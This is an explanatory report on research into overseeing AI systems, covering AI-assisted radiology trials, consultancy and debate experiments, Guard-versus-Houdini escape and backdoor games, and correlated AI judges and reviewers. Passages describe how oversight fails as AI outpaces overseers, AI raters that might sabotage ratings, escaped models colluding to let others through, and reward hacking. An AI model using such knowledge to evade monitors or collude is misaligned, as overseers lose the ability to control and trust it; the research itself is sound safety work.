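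In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested 92 radiologists on 15 mammograms. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the AI was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Those who read mammograms often or had done so recently made about as many errors as the others.

That could be because few of them were specialists. More than half read fewer than ten mammograms a week, while most of the radiologists in the Swedish trial described below read more than 5,000 examinations a year. Most of the AI's errors were also off by only one step on the BI-RADS scale, which even a specialist could miss.

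The researchers also tried to make radiologists more critical of the AI's suggestions. Some could see a heatmap of the areas behind each suggestion, and some could also see which features of the case had supposedly counted for and against cancer. Others first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both. None of this significantly changed how many errors they made, so telling reviewers that an AI makes mistakes may do little to help them find those mistakes.

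In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 kinds of chest X-ray diagnosis. They found that none of years of experience, subspecialty or familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted whether AI would help a radiologist overall, or by how much.

This seems to contradict the results from Singapore and the collapsed-lung study, possibly because those studies compared specialists with trainees or with people who had never trained as radiologists, while Yu and colleagues compared radiologists with one another. Learning to read X-rays may matter much more than another ten years of reading them. In Anthropic's coding data, too, most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users. But the mammogram ratings suggest that long experience can still matter when the AI is wrong, since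 the very experienced radiologists corrected nearly twice as many errors as the moderately experienced ones.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient that the AI didn't have did. In radiology, as in software, a person may add most by knowing something about the case that the AI doesn't.

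The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same faint shadow, for example, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both judgments rest on that shadow. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone.

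Radiologists can trust an AI too little on average and still trust it too much when it is wrong. A radiologist who can't tell the AI's good suggestions from its bad ones will reject some of the good ones and accept some of the bad ones.

### Fewer readings by the same experts

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden's national screening programme. The trial randomly assigned half of the women to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, and half to a method that used AI.

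In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 9 or less, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologist first read the image with the marks hidden. If a mammogram was among the riskiest 1%, the radiologist was supposed to call the woman back for further tests unless it was an obvious false alarm.

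| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no more false alarms. The difference in later cancers, diagnosed between screenings or within two years, could be due to chance. But the trial was large enough to show that AI was unlikely to have raised the number of these cancers by a fifth or more.

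The trial reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) didn't test whether screening with AI needs less expertise, because the same radiologists read mammograms with and without AI. There were 16 breast radiologists, 14 of whom had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read. The number of expert readings per woman was about 2.1 without AI and 1.2 with it.

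Each reading may even have demanded more skill. In an interim report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues show that 92% of the mammograms in the AI group had only one reader, so no second radiologist would see a cancer the first had missed. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, which excluded one of the 16. Lång and colleagues warn that the results may not hold where most readers are less experienced, and they expect the qualification for reading alone with AI to need revision.

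The researchers counted readings and didn't measure time. At 50 readings an hour, the speed they assume, the full trial's 48,444 fewer readings would have saved about 970 hours of radiologists' time. A hospital short of breast radiologists could use that time for other work, but it couldn't assume that a first-year resident could do the remaining readings.

The AI helped partly by showing the radiologists where cancer was likely. In the interim results, from 80,000 women, 7% of the AI group's mammograms scored 10, but these contained 85% of the cancers that the group's radiologists found. The radiologists found about one cancer for every 5,000 mammograms that scored 7 or less.

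The researchers showed radiologists the AI's scores even though a low score might have made them careless, since people tend to miss rare targets. The researchers expected a low score to make radiologists slower to raise a false alarm and a high score to make them slower to dismiss a cancer, so they were trying to use automation bias rather than remove it. The results suggest that this worked. However, Lång and colleagues caution that radiologists may come to rely on AI too much once it has a reputation for being safe, and the trial didn't test whether radiologists lose skill over time.

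### From images to agents

An expert can read a mammogram from scratch in about a minute, and she can do it before looking at the AI's answer, which probably helps. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite research finding that older detection software did more harm when radiologists saw its output immediately than when they saw it after their own reading. In the aneurysm experiment, the doctors had to look at the AI's marks first, which may be one reason the beginners were so easily swayed.

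The engineer at the online shop can't write her own version of a 500-line change before each review, and nobody can for a task that takes a working week. The closest she could come would be to write down what a partial refund should include before she opens the agent's code.

Radiologists in these experiments also knew what question they had to answer, such as which BI-RADS category fitted an image. An agent makes many decisions as it works, and the reviewer may not realise that it has made some of them, such as what to do about the delivery charge. Reviewers of agents may therefore need more context knowledge than the radiology experiments suggest.

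In most of these studies, the AI gave a score, a category or marks on an image, and none tested an AI that argues with the person checking it. Agents also explain their work and argue for it. An explanation might help a specialist spot an error but make the same error more convincing to a beginner, which would widen the gap between them.

Researchers also often made the AI wrong in a quarter or more of cases so that they could measure the effect with a few dozen readers. Reviewers of a good agent would see errors much less often and might be less alert to them. On the other hand, no patient depended on the answers in these experiments, so some participants may have been less careful than they are at work.

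Software companies would also struggle to run a trial like the Swedish one on the people who review their agents' work, because they would replace the agent many times before they had an answer. The Swedish researchers had to follow the women for at least two years after screening to count the cancers that radiologists had missed. They enrolled the first participants in April 2021 and published the final results in January 2026, using one version of the software throughout.

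## Can AI assistance let non-experts judge expert-level answers?

With an AI's help, non-experts usually judge expert-level answers better than they would alone. But they rarely do better than if they had simply accepted the AI's answer, and some kinds of help make them less likely to notice when the AI is wrong.

If AI assistance could fully replace expertise, a company wouldn't need to hire lawyers or doctors to oversee agents that do legal or medical work. Most experiments that test this use short questions with two or four possible answers, because the researchers have to know which answer is right.

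### The gap between experts and non-experts

Web access does surprisingly little to bring non-experts up to expert level. In 2023, researchers published GPQA, a test of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts chose the right one of four answers 34% of the time, although they had full web access and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing would score 25%. People with or pursuing a PhD in the subject scored 65%, or 74% excluding questions they later judged to be flawed.

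GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, but the best models have since overtaken the experts. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on the 198 hardest questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* no longer includes new models because scores are so close to the maximum. The comparison with experts isn't exact, since the 198 questions include only those that both expert checkers answered correctly.

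A non-expert who just wants the right answer to such a question should now copy the best model, but an overseer also has to know when the model is wrong, which she can't learn by copying it.

### Sandwiching, consultancy and debate

In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching, which uses a model that is better at a task than non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts do the task with the model's help but without asking an expert. Researchers then compare the results with the experts' judgement. If the two match, the non-experts have successfully supervised a model that is more capable than they are.

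For example, a non-expert might have to decide which of two statements about the 1970s is true. One is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The other is that it funded research into such flights but lost interest after concluding they weren't viable. An aviation historian would know that the first is true.

In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer the researchers assign it, and that answer is wrong half the time. The judge can ask it questions before she decides. A consultant assigned the second statement could talk at length about the research without mentioning Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it prefers, which is closer to how people normally use AI.

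Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and the judge picks an answer. In a debate on the supersonic question, one AI pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and that the American ban kept it off profitable routes. The other insisted that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist in working form. A judge who has never heard of Concorde has to work out which AI is making things up.

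Debate relies on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. If so, the judge needs to know much less than the debaters, because the honest one will point out the other's mistakes. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) raises the problem that some good judgements rest on patterns that are hard to put into words. A wrong answer might then be easier to defend than the right one. A radiologist who can't explain why a shadow worries her could lose an argument to someone who has an explanation for it.

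### Early successes

The first experiments were encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people chat with a language model while answering difficult questions, some testing factual knowledge and others about a long story. People using the model did better than the model alone or people without it. That year, Saunders and colleagues also found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read an AI's criticisms, according to *FindTheFlaws*.

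Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that people judged more accurately after a debate than after consultancy. To imitate an expert's advantage, the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't. Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while stronger consultants made them less accurate.

OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) is a model that points out mistakes in AI-written code. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, *Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025).

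Consultancy is also easy to beat when the consultant is wrong half the time, because it will mislead anyone who trusts it. A real AI system may be right far more often, in which case people can do well just by agreeing with it. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model.

### Questioning an AI that is usually right

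In the first of their two studies, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, with two possible answers per question. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered, questioned an OpenAI chatbot, then answered again. They knew the chatbot was usually but not always right, and they weren't allowed to look anything up. The researchers had put the questions directly to the chatbot beforehand, and it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

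Talking to the chatbot raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its original answers. By the break-even formula, a reviewer improves on an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time only if her catch rate is more than three times her false-alarm rate. The participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot had got wrong, a catch rate of 38%. Their overall score implies that they also rejected about 18% of its correct answers, so their catch rate was only about twice their false-alarm rate.

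Some of those 72 successes didn't come from good judgement. In 20 cases, the chatbot gave the right answer this time. In another 40, people got it to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Looking for contradictions would work less well on a model whose wrong answers are consistent.

Half of the participants read the chatbot's arguments for both answers before they questioned it. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But they did clearly better on the questions the chatbot got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so someone should repeat it before anyone relies on it.

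In the second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, which were again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also got a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. One question was which of two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral was better. The list for that question included *klaku* and *krixa*, the only words that differed between the two.

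The freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help, so a better list might have made a difference. The online research raised people's confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers, though less than it raised their confidence in the right ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A person who checks three minor claims and finds them true may trust the conclusion more, even if a fourth is wrong.

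Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen the answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but seeing the AI's answers may lower good researchers' scores towards the AI's own, as well as raise weak researchers' scores.

### Knowing some answers and accepting the rest

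Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the data from Bowman and colleagues' encouraging experiment. On the factual questions, people who answered incorrectly had sent the model an average of 5.6 messages, compared with 4.5 for people who answered correctly. A repeat of the experiment showed the same pattern. If questioning the model had been exposing its mistakes, we would expect longer conversations to have helped.

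The reanalysis suggests that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose the model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a person knows the answers to 30, of which the model would get 21 right. If she answers those 30 herself and accepts the model's answers to the other 70, of which 49 are right, she will score 79, beating the model without judging any of its answers. But if a better model gets 96% of every kind of question right, the same strategy will gain her only about one point.

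This explanation isn't certain, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. It doesn't explain the results for the questions about stories, where conversation length made no difference.

### Debate with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The supersonic question comes from its set of 100 questions, which covers ten scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

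| Who decided | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| 80 people who questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| 92 people who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| 72 groups of three who read a debate, by majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| The same groups, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Among the 92 people who read a debate, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four did the opposite. The consultant led 16 people to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. It still raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger increase than debate produced.

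The debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, partly because about half of its judges held a mistaken general belief, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Those judges improved from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the wrong statement. The group had only 92 judges, so its final score of 57.6% could be luck. But people in two of the other experiments also read debates, which they later discussed with others. Across all three experiments, debate raised accuracy from about 48% to 59%, which would be hard to explain by chance.

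Discussion didn't help. People who talked in small groups after a debate were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. For the table, the researchers later grouped people who had read the same debate and counted their votes, so those groups never met.

Majority voting did about as well as simple probability predicts. If each of three people is right with probability p and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 63% for p = 0.59. A vote would need about 50 such people to be right 90% of the time. Even that assumes their mistakes are unrelated, which is unlikely when everyone has read the same debate.

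After debates, people's confidence was a useful signal of whether their judgements were right. They rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100 for only 28% of judgements, and 75% of those were right. An organisation could accept those judgements and send the rest to an expert, but a quarter of the ones it accepted would still be wrong.

### How close is this to expert judgement?

Scores on two-way questions look better than they are, because guessing already scores 50%. Suppose people know some of the answers and guess the rest. If they score s on questions with n options, the share they know is

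(s − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

| Judges | Options | Score | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with the web, GPQA | 4 | 34% | 12% |
| Experts, GPQA | 4 | 65% | 53% |
| Non-experts alone, first Recchia study | 2 | 55% | 10% |
| The same people after questioning the chatbot | 2 | 71% | 42% |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's answer and the web | 2 | 74% | 48% |
| Individuals after a debate, Carro | 2 | 57.6% | 15% |
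| Groups of three, weighted vote, Carro | 2 | 65.3% | 31% |

The questions differ in difficulty, so the table can't show which kind of help works best. The 42% and 48% are also weak evidence of how well people judged the answers, because anyone who accepted all of the AI's answers would have scored 50%.

By this formula, experts would score about 77% on two-way questions as hard as those in GPQA. They would probably score much higher on the questions in Carro and colleagues' experiments, since anyone who knows that Concorde carried passengers would almost certainly get the supersonic question right. But the researchers didn't test any experts or have any check the statements. Debate moved people toward the correct answers, but a group of three was still wrong about a third of the time, which is far too often for an organisation to rely on debate instead of an expert.

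### Sharing the work between people and AI

Researchers at Google DeepMind propose giving people only the cases where they are likely to do better than the AI. Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence many times as accurate or inaccurate. The share of its ratings that agreed served as the measure of its confidence.

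| Who rated the sentences | Right |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the sentences it was unsure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The AI was unsure about 280 sentences, meaning that at most 62% of its ratings for each one agreed. It judged 60.5% of these correctly, while a majority vote of people judged 71.3% correctly. People had to rate only these sentences, 15% of the total, and the best combination of AI and human ratings made 29% fewer mistakes than the AI alone. The 62% cutoff was chosen because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

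When the AI showed raters its reasoning and verdict, they were more accurate if it was right but less accurate if it was wrong. The only help that significantly raised overall accuracy was a list of search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. With this list, individual raters were right more often when the AI was right (79%, up from 71%) and no less often when it was wrong. Showing raters arguments for both verdicts, similar to a one-round debate, made no significant difference.

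The benefit didn't last. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, who had more practice by then, individuals working alone were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Assistance that helps beginners may therefore be unsuitable for more experienced raters.

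Jain and colleagues give three reasons to keep people involved even if AI becomes the better rater overall. People may still notice mistakes that AI misses, and a system that tries to exploit raters' weaknesses would have to fool both people and AI. People also have to confirm that an AI is acting on human values, which change over time. And an AI rater might sabotage the ratings, so people need some way to check it. The data support only the first reason, and only for fact-checking.

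### Why the approach is hard to extend

Two later tests on more varied tasks found little or no gain. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,586 questions that tested knowledge, reading and the ability to detect deception. GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time, and adding people where it seemed unsure raised this to only 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

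On the questions where the AI was least sure, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3% when they could see its two most likely answers, mostly because they adopted its correct suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, they didn't improve significantly. Another method split each question into smaller ones and gave people the parts the AI was unsure about. This helped with reading and fact-finding but not with spotting deception, perhaps because the smaller questions were about what the conversation said rather than whether the AI was being honest.

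Some of DeepMind's researchers have since left to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit with an initial $11 million grant for this work. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Because they often made different mistakes, someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time. People's mistakes overlapped less with each model's than Claude's and Gemini's overlapped with each other, which is a reason to use a human rather than another model as the second reviewer.

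Nobody knows in advance whether to believe the human answer or the AI answer. The many methods tested for choosing between them did on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better of the two throughout. AI help also made people's answers more like the AI's. When Claude Sonnet was wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, but groups that saw its three most likely answers were right only 20.6% of the time. These comparisons weren't randomised, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

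The same thing happened when groups judged whether an agent's detailed plan was safe, which was the task closest to overseeing an agent. Unaided groups recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans, while groups with AI help recognised 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the method. The groups with AI help were better at approving safe plans, so if most plans were safe, their overall accuracy could be higher even though they let more unsafe plans through.

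At the online shop, an AI reviewer could follow DeepMind's approach by showing the engineer the refund calculation next to the delivery policy without saying whether they match, so she would have to compare them herself. But if nobody had written the policy down, the AI might show no uncertainty about the refund and never send it to her.

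## Does the assistance keep working as the overseen AI gets further ahead?

Oversight seems to get less reliable as an AI gets further ahead of its overseer, but how quickly depends on the task. AI critics can help if they spot errors better than the overseer does and the overseer checks their claims. But they tend to miss the same errors as each other, so adding more of them is a poor substitute for adding an expert.

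Experiments that test people with one or two models can't show what happens as the overseen AI gets further ahead. Researchers can study that more easily with AI overseers, because they can choose models of many strengths.

### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. They rate the players with Elo, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings gives each player's chance of winning. If the Guard has rating G and the Houdini has rating H, the Guard wins with probability

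p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard rated 1,000 beats a Houdini rated 1,000 half the time. It wins 24% of the time against a Houdini rated 1,200 and 9% of the time against one rated 1,400.

Each model has one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, and both differ from game to game. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then estimated how much each of a model's game ratings rises with its Chatbot Arena rating. If general ability helps the Houdini more than the Guard, oversight gets harder as both improve.

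| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who gains more from general ability | Success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which of six players is secretly eliminating the others | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Guard | 9.4% |

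These success rates already assume that the overseers work in the best number of steps, as explained below. They generally fall further as the gap grows. In Debate they level off near the 50% a judge could get by guessing, and 51.7% is only slightly above that.

The figures are rough. The strongest model tested was only 274 points above the weakest, so the results for a 400-point gap are extrapolated from the fitted lines. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they misbehaved because the researchers told them to. The backdoors were often obvious to people. More capable Houdinis were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

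The trends in Debate and Wargames are more encouraging than the success rates. In Debate, more capable judges were right more often, while more capable debaters made little difference. In Wargames, capability at guarding likewise mattered more than capability at escaping. If that holds for people, a better overseer could remain useful against a much stronger AI.

### Overseeing in several steps

Engels and colleagues also consider overseeing in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on. If this worked, a person would need only enough expertise to oversee the first model.

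Suppose the Guard has a 600-point advantage in a game when both players have the same general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point in the game. A Houdini with 1,200 more points of general ability is then 600 points ahead in the game, and the Guard wins 3% of the time. With five models evenly spaced between them, each Guard faces a Houdini with 200 more points of general ability. Each Guard is then 400 points ahead in the game and wins 91% of the time. The chance that all six Guards win, as they must, is 0.91⁶, or about 56%.

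Extra steps make oversight less likely to succeed if the game doesn't favour the Guard. When players of equal ability have equal chances, a Guard facing a 400-point gap wins 9% of the time in one step. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points lowers the chance to 6% (0.24²), because oversight has to succeed at both steps.

In three of the four games, the best number of steps rose as the gap grew. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a middle range of gaps, and one step was best for larger gaps. The calculation multiplies the chances as if each step were independent, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true in practice. For example, a Houdini that slips past its Guard becomes the next Guard, and it might let others through on purpose.

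### Tests with weaker AI judges

Newer experiments test whether a weaker AI judge, given some help, can assess a stronger model's answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The paper compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

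The critic helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It made no clear difference in the other two. Where it helped, it did so mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers, without rejecting many more right ones.

The critic seemed to help only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In one of the pairings where the critic didn't help, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts examined when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. At the online shop, an engineer who reads an AI reviewer's comment that the refund is wrong could likewise work through an example or accept the comment without checking it.

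All the debating models were also better at checking answers than at producing them. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems and judged 76% to 91% of answers correctly. But this was just as true in the pairings where debate had no effect, so being better at checking wasn't enough to make debate help. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument didn't change the result. The two conditions are still a hypothesis, because the evidence comes from only five pairings, all on tasks that a computer can grade.

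Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two stronger models cooperate on 620 expert-level questions where they disagreed and one was right. The models looked for the exact point they disagreed about, and either could change its position instead of defending it throughout. Weak judges were then right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a debate and 57.0% after reading each model's separate arguments.

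However, the judges made almost no decisions of their own. The two models reached agreement on 607 questions, and the judge adopted their shared answer on 605. Always accepting the original answer of the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6%. The method improved on debate most with the weakest judges, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate. The judge needs less knowledge only because it relies on the other models more heavily. Jiang and colleagues assume that those models are honest and warn that the models may agree on a wrong answer.

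Carro and colleagues, whose human judges became more accurate after reading debates, also gave the debates to AI judges.

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.2's gain is probably not due to chance, but the evidence is borderline. Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be due to chance. Gemma is a very small model, and with debate it did no better than random guessing.

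### What AI judges can show about human ones

AI judges make it practical to test many variations. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 AI judgements but only 507 human ones. Researchers can also change a judge's ability while keeping everything else the same. This helps them find conditions worth testing on people, such as whether the critic is better than the judge. Results with AI judges also matter directly to companies that use AI to grade AI.

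Results from AI judges are weak evidence of how well people would do. Most of Carro and colleagues' AI judges already knew most of the answers, so debate could raise their accuracy only a little but could lower it a lot, whereas the people started at about the level of guessing. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed some AI judges to hold a mistaken belief about the topic. Under that instruction, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8%, while it helped people with mistaken beliefs. But a model instructed to believe something may not respond to evidence as a person with a sincere belief would. Unlike human reviewers, AI judges also don't get bored or run short of time at the end of the day.

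Tests on finished answers may also miss some of debate's value. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate helps mainly while a model is being trained on an AI judge's ratings. Debate helped keep the judge reliable as the model learned, and so reduced reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high ratings without doing the task well.

### Can AI critics replace expert reviewers?

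If a critic has to be better than the judge, a company might hope to do without the judge and rely on strong AI critics. Scientific peer review is a good place to test this, because experts already write detailed criticisms of other people's work.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' reviewers had written some of the criticisms, and three AI agents had written the rest. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence.

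| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human overall, although more of its criticisms were wrong. The comparison isn't quite even, because each AI could make at most five criticisms per paper, while people could make any number. An AI that picks its five strongest points will probably have a higher average than a person who lists everything. The best human reviewers raised about twice as many good criticisms in total as GPT-5.2.

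About 26% of the AI criticisms had no match in any human review, and 82% of these were correct. The agents were especially good at laborious checks, such as reading the code submitted with a paper. One scientist was impressed by this and admitted that they don't regularly read the code themselves, because it takes too long.

But the AI reviewers often repeated one another. When the researchers paired criticisms from different AI reviewers of the same paper, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% for human reviewers. A single AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's points, about as many as a second human did. Three AI reviewers would together have raised 61% if each had raised 27% independently, but they raised only 46%. Some of that shortfall may come from points that hardly any other reviewer, human or AI, would have raised.

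### Why extra AI reviewers add little

Suppose again that each reviewer misses 20% of flaws, but that no AI can detect 10% of flaws, perhaps because they break a rule that none of the models learned. Each AI then misses that 10% plus a random one in nine of the remaining flaws, which is another 10% of the total.

| Reviewers | Flaws missed if all misses are unrelated | Flaws missed if 10% are invisible to every AI |
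|---|---|---|
| 1 AI | 20% | 20% |
| 2 AIs | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 AIs | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 AIs | almost none | 10.0% |
| 3 AIs and 1 human expert | 0.2% | 2.0% |

The human expert in the last row misses 20% of flaws, the same share as each AI, but her misses are unrelated to theirs. Adding her to three AIs therefore helps far more than adding seven more AIs.

Real AI judges do make related mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when unrelated mistakes would have produced fewer than one such case. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes are worth about as much as

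k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that comes to 2.2 votes. However many judges are added, it can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. "Wrong" here means that a judge disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and people often disagreed among themselves on these questions, so the correlation may be different for outright errors in code.

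Switching to stronger models may not solve the problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two kinds of AI judge graded work against lists of criteria. Their errors were correlated, even when the researchers used the vendors' more advanced models.

Using a mix of models can help when AI judges discuss their answers. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven different models from 58% to 64%, but didn't improve the accuracy of panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than right ones in the mixed panels, and did the opposite in the panels of copies. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no significant difference for either kind of panel.

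When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, not the 99.99% that independent votes would imply. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a way to find claims that an AI panel may have wrongly approved because its members share a blind spot, and to check those claims against sources.

### Errors that take knowledge of the subject

Some shared blind spots come from a lack of knowledge, as with the medical-coding rule that all four models missed in Zietsman's experiments. His first attempt to test professional conventions failed because comments in the code stated the conventions, so Claude only had to compare the code with the comments. A reviewer may also seem to know a rule when it has only noticed that something looks out of place. One function used the wrong time for the start of the "gas day", a period used in energy trading. Amazon's reviewer caught this in all five runs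 while the code contained an unused reference to a time-handling tool, but in only two after Zietsman removed the reference.

All the rules in these tests were public. Zietsman points out that no public experiment can test the most important case, a rule found only in a company's internal documents.

Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026), in *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, give a breakdown of what AI reviewers missed in the 72 student statistics projects mentioned earlier. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with four sets of instructions and compared its reviews with those of other students, which the course instructor had checked and added to. On average, each version found only about a third of the problems in the human reviews. All four versions missed the same 271 problems:

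| Kind of problem | Missed by all four versions |
|---|---|
| Weak argument or unclear purpose | 79 |
| Misread statistical results | 77 |
| Poor figures, tables or notation | 60 |
| No suggestion of how to fix a model | 40 |
| Lack of knowledge about the subject or data | 15 |

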